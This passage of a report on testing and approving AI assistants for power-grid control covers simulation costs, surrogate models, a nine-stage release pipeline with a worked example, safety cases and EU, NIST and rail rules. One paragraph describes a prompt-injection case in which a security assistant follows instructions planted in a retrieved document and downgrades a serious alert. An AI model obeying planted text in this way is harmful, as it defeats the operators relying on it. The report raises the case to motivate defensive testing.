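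A team can check its list against incidents at other companies. If three of 12 incidents involved something that the list cannot describe, such as silent alarms, the list is incomplete and the team knows what to add. The team can also use the operating log to make a rough Good-Turing estimate of the chance that tomorrow brings a new condition. If six days in a year each had a condition that occurred on no other day, that chance is about 6/365, or 1.6%. The days aren't independent draws, because weather changes with the seasons and storms can last several days. The estimate also includes only conditions that someone noticed, and an alarm system that fails silently on a quiet day may leave no entry in the log.

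## What the tests cost

Each condition a team adds to its list creates more scenarios to prepare, run and review. The cost of testing has five parts: building and checking the simulator, preparing scenarios, computing, having experts review the failures, and repeating much of this after each change. Most published figures cover computing, which is often not the largest part.

### Building the simulator and preparing scenarios

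*AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) describes a grid study that took 3.8 days from the first message to the final report. Two AI agents, supervised by engineers, tested how a large battery and a data centre would ride through faults on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid.

The most time-consuming problem was the slow simulator. It rebuilt a large matrix at every iteration, and the agent looked for the cause only after an engineer pointed out that a run shouldn't take days. The repair then produced a false voltage collapse. Kemabonta and colleagues list ten errors. They caught six themselves, and the agents' checks caught two. The researchers sent at least 63 messages but don't report their working hours, so the labour cost is unknown. They started from a public grid model, whereas a utility would have to build and check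 its own.

Loading a real network takes time too. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool that suggests switching actions to relieve congestion. Planners at two European grid operators are trying it out. Importing the grid model takes seven of the 15 minutes available, partly because the model arrives in more than 50 pieces.

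Some of the work of generating scenarios is wasted. In *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated random operating states to train a fast substitute for dynamic simulation. They discarded the 26% that had no power-flow solution, so they needed about 135 attempts for every hundred usable cases. Most of the discarded cases had high demand, so a team that replaces them with random new ones ends up with fewer hard cases than it planned.

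Marchesini and colleagues spent 72 hours of cluster time ranking possible switching actions before training any controllers for their benchmark.

### A million simulated weeks

The 2026 grid competition gives an idea of how long it would take to do the million random runs needed to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The controller from Krame Kadurha and colleagues used 17,384 seconds of computing time on 208 simulated weeks:

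17,384 / 208 ≈ 84 seconds per week

1,000,000 weeks × 84 seconds ≈ 970 days

The other four of the top five entries used between 6,744 and 57,763 seconds, or 32 to 278 seconds per week. Running a million weeks would take about a year with the fastest of these and nearly nine years with the slowest. Even a controller that is fast enough for the control room can therefore take years to validate.

These figures exclude the time needed to simulate the network. In a later test, the controller compared two settings on ten scenarios in one hour, which allows up to 180 seconds per run. This suggests that simulation may roughly double the total, although part of the hour may have been a safety margin.

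Random scenarios don't depend on one another, so a team can run them in parallel. A hundred machines would finish the million weeks in ten days, and a thousand would finish in about one. Adding machines speeds up an adversarial search less, because each batch of scenarios depends on the results of the previous batch.

Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (2025) quotes a late-2024 cloud price of $4.13 an hour for a machine with 96 processor cores. At that price, a million simulated weeks would cost about $1,000 if each needs one core, or about $96,000 if each needs the whole machine. The competition paper doesn't specify the machine used, so the true cost could be anywhere in that range.

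Using language-model agents adds a charge for each token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. In tests by Tsybina and colleagues, a correct answer took about 17,000 tokens on a 100-bus grid and about 40,000 on a 1,000-bus grid. Wrong answers took more, up to 78,000, because the agent kept trying to correct them. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a million attempts on the larger grid would cost at least $40,000.

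### Run times at different levels of detail

The competition uses AC power flow. More detailed models take much longer, as these measurements show:

| Type of model | Network | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| DC power flow | European operator's grid, 872 lines and transformers | About 2,800 switching plans per second |
| AC power flow | The same grid | About 2.6 switching plans per second |
| Dynamic simulation | Synthetic Texas grid, 2,000 buses | 18 seconds per simulated second |
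| Electromagnetic transient simulation | 21-bus part of the Texas grid | 54 seconds per simulated second |

The first two rows come from Westerbeck and colleagues. Checking a plan means calculating the flows after each of several hundred possible outages. The AC figure is an estimate based on the number of plans that passed. The DC program ran on a graphics processor (GPU) and the AC program on ordinary processors, so the difference is partly due to hardware.

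The last two rows come from Kemabonta and colleagues. At those speeds, one simulated week would take 126 days with the dynamic model and more than a year with the electromagnetic one, even though that model covers only 21 buses. *Unifying Power Flow and Electromagnetic Transient Modeling* (2026) compares run times more directly on grids of 4 to 16 buses, where electromagnetic simulation took about six million times as long as AC power flow to find the same kind of steady state.

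Shorter time steps can greatly increase computing time. In *A Heterogeneous Multiscale Method for Efficient Simulation of Power Systems* (2025), a standard electromagnetic program took 12,726 seconds to simulate a 390-bus grid in 5-microsecond steps and 650 seconds in 100-microsecond steps, but the largest error rose from 0.09% to 1.5% with the longer steps. Whether the larger error matters depends on how close the result is to a limit. Kemabonta and colleagues ran 42 cases at both 10 and 20 microseconds, and the shorter step doubled the computing time without changing any verdicts.

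Simulations of road traffic can be much faster than those of power grids. Wang and colleagues used three weeks of cluster time to test their self-driving car. One direction of approach alone took 707 million runs, so the cluster must have averaged at least 390 runs a second. Each run covered a brief encounter between two vehicles, while a week on the 118-bus grid involves 2,016 decisions.

### Screening with a cheaper model

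A common way to save time is to screen many cases with a fast model and confirm the interesting ones with a detailed model. Westerbeck and colleagues use this method to find good switching plans, but a team could also use it to search for failures. Their fast DC program checked 512,128 plans for one operator in three minutes. About 790 of these went on to the detailed AC program, which had a five-minute limit, and 16.9% of them passed. Checking all the plans with the AC program would have taken about 54 hours.

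A quarter of the plans that reached the AC check failed because they made overloads worse or more widespread, although the DC model had predicted an improvement. These mistakes only waste some computing time. Good plans that the DC model wrongly rejected never reached the AC check, so nobody knows how many there were. In a search for failures, each wrong rejection would be a missed failure.

*Unifying Power Flow and Electromagnetic Transient Modeling* shows that a fast model can report too few violations of one kind and too many of another. Its test removes one generator at a time from a 39-bus grid with many wind, solar or battery units. For the outages where ordinary AC power flow found a solution, it reported two line overloads and 68 voltage violations, while electromagnetic simulation found four overloads and 24 voltage violations. A new method in the same paper found exactly the same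 violations as the electromagnetic simulation, and on large grids it took at most about seven times as much computing time as power flow. Like power flow, it calculates only steady states.

*A Dynamic Phasor Framework for Analysis of Subsynchronous Oscillations in Multi-Machine Systems* (2026) offers a compromise between detail and speed for problems that develop over several seconds. Its model tracks changes in the size and timing of the voltage and current waves without calculating every point on them. On average, it ran 12 times faster than electromagnetic simulation.

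Whichever screen a team uses, it should also run a random sample of the rejected cases in the detailed model to estimate how many failures the screen missed. Suppose the screen rejects 100,000 cases and the team runs 300 of them without finding a failure. By the rule of three, at 95% confidence, up to 1% of the rejected cases, or 1,000, could still be failures.

### What surrogates save

Besides choosing scenarios, a surrogate can replace a slow simulator. Zhao and colleagues' surrogate predicts how a grid responds to a fault or a sudden change in demand over the following ten seconds. It takes a few thousandths of a second, compared with several seconds for the simulator, a speed-up of 924 to 1,232 times.

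That comparison is between a GPU and a single processor core. In *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (Donnot, Tazi and colleagues, 2026), the fastest conventional power-flow program tested was on average 16 times faster on a full processor than on one core. The fastest learned surrogate beat the single core but not the full processor. If dynamic simulation gained as much from a full processor, Zhao and colleagues' speed-up would fall to between 58 and 77 times, which is still large.

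Donnot wrote the conventional program that won, but the team checked the physics-based programs' answers with a separate script. The team also used surrogates that nobody had adapted to the largest grids. They note that learned models have done better on harder tasks, such as finding the cheapest safe way to run a grid.

Surrogates tend to be least accurate where testers need them most. On a 118-bus grid, the most accurate learned power-flow model had an average error over 1,000 times that of a conventional program. Its error was about 80 times larger still near the point where no solution exists.

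On the nine grids used to train it, the surrogate for dynamic simulation was typically off by 3% to 10% of the movement it was predicting. The error was about 25% on a new 140-bus grid, even after further training on 400 simulations of that grid. The surrogate's equations also force its internal state to decay over time. This keeps the predictions stable, but the surrogate can't represent a swing that grows without limit, as happens when a generator falls out of step with the grid. Using the surrogate alone to decide that a case is safe would be risky.

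It is safer to use a surrogate only to select the runs, and the real simulator to test whether they fail. Yang and colleagues draw random scenarios until their surrogate flags one, then run that one in the real simulator. The search can be slow. If the surrogate flags one scenario in 10,000 and takes three milliseconds for each, finding a scenario takes 30 seconds on average, over a third of the time needed to run a week in the competition. The surrogate can also miss most of the failing scenarios, as it did in the pursuit task described earlier.

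### Reviewing the failures

An expert has to decide whether each failure is real and whether the system under test caused it. In the Texas study, at least one generator fell out of step in each of the 44 dynamic simulations. The engineers repeated 15 of them without the battery and data centre. In 13 of those, the same generators fell out of step, so the new equipment did not cause those failures. The engineers did not repeat the other 29 simulations, so the cause of those failures is unclear.

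A rough formula for the cost of review is

review cost = failures × hours per failure × cost per hour

In a notice about the cost of a new planning rule, the US energy regulator FERC (2025) puts an electrical engineer's pay and benefits at $79.31 an hour. If an engineer takes two hours to review each failure, reviewing 100 failures costs about $16,000.

About 100 failures are enough to measure any low failure rate to within 10%, so the review costs about the same however safe the system is. Computing costs more for a safer system because it takes more runs to produce those failures. The table uses 84 seconds per run and the cloud price above, first for one core per run and then for a whole machine.

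| Failure rate | Runs needed | Computing time on one machine | Computing cost | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (the competition controller) | 1,100 | 26 hours | $1 to $105 | $16,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 970 days | $1,000 to $96,000 | $16,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 265 years | $100,000 to $9.6 million | $16,000 |

Importance sampling and splitting can greatly reduce the number of runs needed in the lower rows. They save little in the top row, where engineers' time is nearly the whole cost.

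### Repeating the tests after a change

The 33 evaluations that Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran while developing their controller took 6.6 days of computing in total, if each took as long as the one they timed. Systems that learn may also need retraining after a change. Marchesini and colleagues limited each training run to 48 hours.

A team can save time by keeping every scenario that caused a failure and running those first after a change. Running a hundred such scenarios takes 2.3 hours at 84 seconds each. If the new version still fails in a scenario it was meant to fix, the team can stop there. If it passes them all, the team still needs fresh scenarios to estimate the failure rate, because the change may have caused new failures elsewhere.

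Testers can save time by stopping a test once the system can no longer pass. Suppose the pass mark allows one failure in 1,000 runs. A system with a true failure rate of 5% will reach its second failure after about 40 runs on average, so the test takes less than an hour instead of 23 hours. Stopping then can't turn a pass into a fail, but a system that passes still needs all 1,000 runs.

Stopping early doesn't always save time in practice. Before a full AC check of a switching plan, Westerbeck and colleagues first tried only the 20 outages that looked worst in the DC model and dropped the plan if it did badly. On one grid, the full check covered 789 outages, but the short check took almost as long because the software could not run such a small set in parallel. A short check saves time only if

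share of cases it rejects > time for the short check / time for the full check

If the short check takes 90% as long as the full one, it has to reject more than 90% of cases to be worth running.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with a fixed budget should use each additional hour on the method likely to find the most new types of failure. The table gives invented figures for a grid assistant. Each entry is the number of new types of failure the team expects to find in another 100 machine-hours, or about 4,300 simulated weeks.

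| 100 machine-hours | Stress tests | Counterfactual replays | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

With 600 hours, the best choice is the six largest entries: 200 hours of stress tests, 100 of replays and 300 of adversarial search. The expected total is 21.8 types, compared with 20.2 for an equal split. Putting all 600 hours into adversarial search gives 14.7, if its results keep falling by a fifth with each additional 100 hours. Using all three methods therefore matters much more than finding the best split.

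The best use of another 100 hours would be a fourth round of adversarial search, which we expect to find two new types of failure, or one for every 2,150 runs. The team should continue as long as finding a new type is worth more than those runs and the engineers' time to review them.

A team won't have these numbers in advance, but it can give each method 100 hours, count the new types of failure each one finds, and then decide where to spend the rest. It should count a type only once if two methods find it, and weight types by severity, because one way to black out a city matters more than several ways to waste a little wind power. Before dividing the rest of the budget among the methods, the team should set aside money for held-out scenarios and retesting, since both come at the end, when the budget is most likely to have run out.

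### Comparing the cost with an outage

The August 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to estimates reported by the joint US–Canadian task force. Suppose a full validation programme costs $2 million, mostly for staff. Even at the lower estimate, the programme pays for itself if it reduces the chance of one such blackout by 1 in 2,000. Few AI systems could cause a blackout on that scale, though. Much of the cost would also fall on customers rather than on the company paying for the tests, so a company that counts only its own losses will probably test too little.

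Testing also delays whatever benefit the system brings. Congestion management in Germany cost €2.9 billion in 2024, according to Westerbeck and colleagues. An assistant that saved 1% of that would be worth about €80,000 a day, so it makes sense to pay for more machines if that shortens the tests by even a few days.

Small utilities have a harder time justifying the cost because much of it doesn't depend on the number of customers. Using one average for all 204 transmission planners, FERC estimates that a new rule on planning for extreme heat and cold will require 56 hours of paperwork a year from each, on top of the studies themselves.

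A $2 million testing programme would cost 40 cents per customer for a company with five million customers, but $100 per customer for one with 20,000. The small company also has less to lose. If its worst outage would cost $10 million, the programme would have to reduce the chance of that outage by 20 percentage points to pay for itself.

Several small utilities could share a simulator or pay a supplier to test one assistant for all of them, which would spread the cost of the software and expert staff. They would still need some tests on each network, because an assistant that works well on one grid may fail on another with different lines, generators and operating rules.

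## Assembling the pipeline and deciding on release

A release decision draws on all of these tests, so the team must decide what order to run them in, what counts as passing each one and what to do after a failure. No organisation has published a complete run of such a pipeline for infrastructure AI. The nine stages in the table combine parts that separate teams have tried on different systems.

| Stage | Input | Output | Pass condition |
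|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulator check | Recorded events, some of them kept back from tuning | Size of the simulator's errors | Errors on the kept-back events are smaller than the safety margins the later stages have to judge |
| 2. Routine and N-1 cases | Ordinary days, and every single outage on each of them | A result for each case | No failures within the claimed conditions |
| 3. Stress set | Harsher conditions, labelled by severity | Losses at each severity, for the system and the baseline | No case in which the system does far more damage than the baseline |
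| 4. Replays | Recorded failures, near misses and ordinary days | Events that would have ended differently | No event that operators handled and the system would have made worse |
| 5. Adversarial search | Permitted outages and false readings, with likelihoods | Failures grouped by cause | No unresolved cause that a competent operator would have avoided |
| 6. Failure-rate estimate | Random scenarios from a stated distribution | A rate with an upper bound | Upper bound below the limit in the claim |
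| 7. Held-out test | Scenarios that someone outside the team has kept secret | The same rate and bound | The same limit, at the first attempt |
| 8. Trial alongside operators | Live data, with no control over the network | A log of advice, delays and disagreements | Advice arrives in time, and engineers can explain every serious disagreement |
| 9. Limited release | One area, load range and period | A record of real decisions | No stop condition met before the review date |

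Stages 2 to 5 usually lead to changes in the system, so the team should freeze the system before counting failures in stage 6. Estimating the failure rate is also practice for the held-out test, which the team can run only once.

Aircraft collision avoidance comes closest to the full sequence. Its testers combined an adversarial search, a direct comparison with the older system and 75 million random encounters. For the other simulated stages, the nearest examples come from different fields:

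- Stage 1: the simulation of the Texas blackout that Wu and colleagues compared with the real one
- Stage 2: the N-1 checks that grid companies already run
- Stage 3: the stress test by Hu and colleagues, who fixed the severity beforehand
- Stage 4: Waymo's replays of fatal crashes
- Stage 7: the 2026 grid competition, which scored its entries on 208 new weeks

The last two stages are the least documented. Planners at two European grid operators are trying out the switching tool from Westerbeck and colleagues, and the FAA used SMART at three airports before extending it nationwide. In both cases, staff can act on the advice. Published results are hard to find for an AI that ran on live grid data without showing operators its advice.

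### What happens to a failure

A failure at any stage should start the same five steps:

1. Reproduce it with the same seed and software, then with other seeds.
2. Judge whether it could happen on the real network.
3. Find the cause by changing one thing at a time.
4. Fix the cause.
5. Add the case to the regression set, the saved cases that every later version has to pass.

In step 2, the engineer reaches one of three verdicts. If the case is impossible, the team corrects the simulator or the scenario generator. If the case is possible but no response would have helped, it goes to the people who plan the network. If some response would have helped, the case counts against the AI. Someone who did not build the system should make this judgement and record a reason for every case they dismiss, because a team close to its deadline will dismiss too many failures as implausible.

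In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026) say that a report of a successful attack on an AI system should describe the attacker's abilities, the behaviour the attack caused, how often the attack works, which objective it defeats, the harm and a recommended fix. They also warn that a model error is evidence of a successful attack only if there is a feasible way to cause it and it defeats one of the system's objectives. The same kind of report suits an accidental failure if it describes the disturbance instead of the attacker.

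The less often a failure recurs, the harder it is to confirm that a fix worked. Suppose a failure appears in three of 20 reruns, or 15%. If the fix changed nothing, there would still be about a 20% chance of ten clean reruns (0.85¹⁰). The team needs 19 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

The regression set should also include close variants of each saved case, such as the same case with demand 5% higher or lower, because a narrow fix may work only for the original.

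If the assistant uses a language model, attacks through text deserve their own test cases. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe a security assistant that retrieves a document containing planted instructions and follows them, downgrading a serious alert without anyone having broken into a computer. A grid assistant that reads maintenance notes could have the same weakness, and tests that alter only meter readings would not find it.

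### One assistant, nine stages

This example uses the assistant for the three-line grid, with invented results. The claim covers afternoons with one line out and up to 1,050 MW flowing to the city. The company wants to be 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than 0.5% of those afternoons.

The team tunes the simulator on 12 recorded outages and checks it on eight others. The largest error in a line's flow is 18 MW. Engineers will therefore use a more detailed model to recheck any later case that ends within 20 MW of a limit.

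**Routine and N-1 cases.** The team runs each of 50 ordinary afternoons four times, once with no outage and once each with the loss of A, B and C. Version 1 of the assistant passes all 200 cases.

The **stress set** now extends beyond the conditions covered by the claim, to 1,200 MW and hot weather, because the real grid will also go beyond them. The assistant passes if it loses at most 100 MW more than the operators' procedure in every test case.

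| 400 stress cases | Operators' procedure | Assistant, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average supply lost | 40 MW | 22 MW |
| Cases with any loss | 160 | 8 |
| Largest loss | 200 MW | 1,100 MW |

Version 1 fails the stage even though it loses about half as much supply on average. Rejecting it would leave more customers without power if the stress cases were as common in reality as in the test, but the team chose the mix of cases, so the average depends on its choices. A blackout of the whole city is also worse than many small cuts that add up to the same number of megawatts, because hospitals and water pumps lose supply together and the grid takes longer to restart. The failure is a reason to repair the assistant rather than abandon it.

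One of the eight blackouts disappears when a second solver finds a power-flow solution that the first one missed. Another comes from a scenario that combines winter heating demand with summer line limits, so the team corrects the scenario generator. The other six all occur because version 1 cannot disconnect customers as a last resort.

Version 2 can disconnect customers, and it passes the six saved cases and their variants. But when the team repeats stage 2, version 2 disconnects 30 MW of customers in three of the 200 routine cases, where cutting wind power would have been enough. Version 3 can disconnect customers only as a last resort. It passes stage 2 and loses no more than 50 MW in any of 400 new stress cases.

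The team replays 40 recorded days, half of them ordinary. Version 3 does at least as well as the operators on 38 of them. On the other two, nobody knows how much wind power was available, and a line overloads if it was at the high end of the plausible range. The team records both days as unresolved and has the search in the next stage cover that full range.

**Adversarial search.** The search is allowed to cause two outages and alter readings by up to 10%. It has 20,000 runs against the assistant and 20,000 against the operators' procedure. It finds that if D fails after A, the assistant is too late in requesting a cut in wind power. The remedy is a new operating rule that no one may connect D to replace A until the wind farms are ready to cut 100 MW within five minutes. That cut would bring B and C down to 475 MW each.

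The search also finds the loss of A followed by the loss of B. Version 3 now loses 400 MW in that case, and no response could lose less, so the case goes to the network planners. The planners also get a case in which all the meters read 10% low, which hides an overload, because operators using the same meters would miss it too.

With 1,000 runs, the team can allow at most one failure and still support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.5%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would then fail the test 26% of the time by chance. With 3,000 runs, the team can allow eight failures and keep the same confidence, and the same assistant would fail the test less than 1% of the time.

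Version 3 fails in four of 3,000 afternoons, which gives an upper bound of 0.31% on its failure rate. In a second set, where storms tend to take out neighbouring lines together, it fails in ten, and the upper bound is 0.57%. The team cannot make its claim for stormy days, so it plans to withhold the advice whenever forecasters issue a storm warning. Operators will then lose the assistant on some of their busiest days.

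For the held-out test, an outside assessor runs 3,000 new afternoons without storms. Version 3 fails in five, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.35%. If each of the three lines fails on one afternoon in 100, the grid has about 11 outage afternoons a year. The observed rate then corresponds to one failure in 55 years, and the upper bound to one in 26 years.

The assistant runs alongside operators for 90 days, receiving live data and recording advice that the operators do not see. Only two or three line outages are likely during the trial, far too few to check the failure rate. The trial is a better test of the data and timing. In 130 of 25,920 five-minute steps, the measurements are more than five minutes old, and the assistant gives advice as if they were current.

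The developers add a guard that withholds advice when the data are old. Data always arrived on time in the held-out test, so the guard would not have changed any decision there and the result remains valid. For late data, the team has to repeat stage 2 and the false-reading tests, then run the trial for another 30 days.

The company cannot learn how operators would use the advice while it is hidden from them, so it invites 12 operators to its training simulator and shows each of them ten deliberately wrong recommendations. They accept 18 of the 120. Operator review is therefore a useful safeguard, but the team cannot count on it to catch every mistake. AI4REALNET has built a platform for sessions of this kind, according to its report on CORDIS.

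In the limited release, operators see the advice for six months, for these lines only, and only when flows are no higher than 1,050 MW and there is no storm warning. The company will suspend the assistant after any recommendation that a power-flow check shows to be unsafe, whether or not an operator followed it. A real overload would be a poor stop condition because, at the measured rate, the first one might not occur for decades.

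### Which changes need which tests

The results apply only to the version of the assistant, the network, the data and the rules used in the tests. The company should decide before release how it will respond to each kind of change.

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining, or a new version of an underlying language model | Regression set, stages 2 to 7 with new held-out scenarios, and a short trial |
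| Network | A new line, a closed power station or revised line limits | Simulator check for the changed part, then stages 2, 3, 5 and 6 |
| Data source | New meters, another forecast supplier or a longer delay | False-reading tests, replays with the new data and a short trial |
| Operating rule | Wind farms get ten minutes to respond instead of five | Stages 2 to 6 for both the assistant and the baseline, and new sessions with operators |
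| Role | The assistant acts by itself instead of advising | Every stage, without the human step |

Maintenance changes a grid's layout almost every day, so the team cannot repeat the tests after each change. It should test a range of layouts in advance and retest only when the layout falls outside that range. If the assistant depends on an outside company's language model, the contract should fix the version and require notice of updates. Otherwise the model could change without the grid company knowing it needs to retest.

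Conditions can also drift without anyone making a change. As electric cars spread, flows might pass 1,050 MW more often each year. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of plant-monitoring systems that watch for conditions "outside verified regions of validity". For the assistant, logging how often flows come within 5% of the tested range would give the team time to extend the tests.

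### From results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and ties each to a result. A useful safety case also states what could prove each claim wrong.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator is accurate enough | Errors of at most 18 MW on eight kept-back outages | Few recorded outages came at high flows |
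| The assistant rarely fails | Five failures in 3,000 held-out afternoons | Lines may fail together more often than the team assumed |
| Failures stay small | No loss above 50 MW in the second stress set | Hazards that nobody listed |
| Operators catch most bad advice | They rejected 85% of the planted mistakes | They knew they were taking part in a test |
| The grid is safe without the assistant | Training sessions with the assistant switched off | Skills fade as operators come to rely on it |

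The last claim matters because the assistant will sometimes be unavailable, for example during storm warnings or when its data are late.

Even a small chance that the simulator is missing something can raise the expected failure rate well above the measured one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it omits a problem that would make the assistant fail on one outage afternoon in ten. That adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 percentage points, to the expected failure rate, which is more than half of the 0.17% measured in the held-out test.

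Safety cases can also become a way to justify a decision people have already made. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, in large part because the people preparing it already assumed the Nimrod was safe. A grid company can guard against this by paying someone to argue against release and by keeping dismissed failures on file.

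The safety case has to state who acts on the AI's output. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches four modes of oversight to infrastructure sectors according to task complexity, risk and the severity of possible consequences. It argues for limits on autonomy because AI that handles ordinary statistical uncertainty well can still handle cascading failures and crises poorly. AI4REALNET uses three levels, from full human control through joint learning by people and AI to full AI control. Under either scheme, a safety case for advice does not cover automatic control, because operators would no longer be there to reject the AI's mistakes, as they did with 102 of the 120 planted ones.

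### Who decides

The developer understands the system best but also gains most from its release. The grid company knows its network and has to deal with bad advice, although its customers suffer much of the harm from an outage. It therefore makes sense for the developer to run the early stages with the company's data, and for an independent assessor to hold the secret scenarios and review the dismissed failures. The company would then decide whether to release the system, subject to a maximum failure rate that the regulator sets on the customers' behalf.

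Railways in the EU already have part of this arrangement. A company that plans a change has to judge whether the change is significant for safety. If it is, an independent body must assess how the company analysed and controlled the risks. The weakness is that the company makes the first judgement itself, and could describe a new AI rescheduling tool as a minor software update.

In European air traffic control, the service provider has to make a documented argument that a change to its systems will be safe and stay safe. The aviation authority decides whether to review that argument, and if it does, the change needs its approval. The US separates these roles less clearly, because the FAA runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, though through separate offices. The same agency therefore uses SMART and judges whether it is safe, which makes it more important to publish the test results.

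### What the rules require

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, and their developers must take measures against manipulated data. Article 9 requires developers to test the systems before release against measures and probability thresholds they have set in advance. The nine stages would fit these articles well, but the Act does not specify a test method, a number of scenarios or an acceptable failure rate. Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 left both articles unchanged.

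Technical standards are meant to fill in the details. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on how suppliers manage quality, and the others are still in development. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules for AI in critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

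The three-line assistant may not count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions: the system must be a safety component, it must help run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, and its user must be a company the government has designated a critical entity. The same assistant would therefore not count as high-risk at a small utility without that designation, and such companies may be the least able to pay for thorough tests.

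In its draft examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies as high-risk a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. But it does not classify a system that warns the control room of a coming outage as high-risk, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. That reasoning does not account for missed warnings. An operator who relies on the system may assume that the grid is safe when no warning appears.

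The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, may settle how the assistant is classified. It excludes AI whose only purpose is something like convenience or better performance, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. A developer could market the assistant as a way to use more wind power, but its bad advice could still black out a city, so it is probably high-risk if a designated company uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

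The 2024 Act lets the supplier assess its own compliance without an outside body, even for a high-risk system of this kind. A grid company that wants an independent held-out test will have to ask for one in its contract.

According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act exempts systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption could tempt a company to postpone a useful repair. After release, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, which is another reason to write the retest rules early.

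#### Guidance from NIST

NIST's profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure was at an early stage in April 2026, when Sheh and Stanley published the concept note. They want the profile to support rigorous testing and to emphasise resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life. They also list predictable behaviour, safe shutdown and "graceful degradation", which means that performance declines gradually under strain. They do not name test methods or pass marks in the note, and they ask companies and regulators where practical guidance is missing.

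A team would have to make each of these aims measurable. The stress set's limit of 100 MW above the baseline's loss is one way to define graceful degradation, and version 1 exceeded it. Predictable behaviour is harder to require of a language model, which can give different answers to the same request. A company could require that the same request always lead to the same switching action, even if the explanation's wording varies.

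#### Grids, aviation and rail

Grid rules mostly govern the state of the network, regardless of who or what planned it. US reliability standards, for example, require transmission operators to assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen after possible outages. An AI assistant that left the grid unable to survive the next outage would put its operator in breach, but the standards do not specify how to test the assistant beforehand. According to Georgia Tech, the US National Academies scheduled a workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 October 2026, with a session on cybersecurity and resilience.

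For much of aviation and rail, the AI Act works through each sector's laws. The July regulation requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. Europe's aviation safety agency published non-binding guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems.

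Under EU rail rules, a company can demonstrate that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, showing that the new system is as safe as a comparable existing one, or estimating the risk directly. A new kind of AI may have no code of practice and no close equivalent, so the company would have to estimate the risk directly. For technical functions whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the usual target is at most one failure per billion operating hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of simulated operation without a failure.

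Railways can avoid requiring that much of an AI. The interlocking, a conventional safety system, blocks conflicting routes no matter what a dispatcher or computer requests. If all of a rescheduling assistant's requests pass through the interlocking, the assistant can still cause long delays but should not be able to send two trains onto the same track. Similarly, a grid company can run a power-flow check on every recommendation. The check would stop many unsafe actions but could not supply advice the assistant failed to give.

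#### The Carnegie proposals

Pendleton and colleagues address their December 2026 proposals to US federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies. They collect practices that have made earlier technologies safer to adopt and apply them to AI in infrastructure. They want these measures in place now, because fixing problems or reversing course will be much more expensive once networks depend on AI.

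Their argument about timing supports a limited release with a review date, but a company can withdraw an assistant only if its staff can still do the work. Regular shifts without the assistant would keep withdrawal possible and show whether operators were losing their skills. Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications. If the assistant's data centre depends on the grid being tested for its electricity or data links, the simulator should cut those off too when the city loses power.
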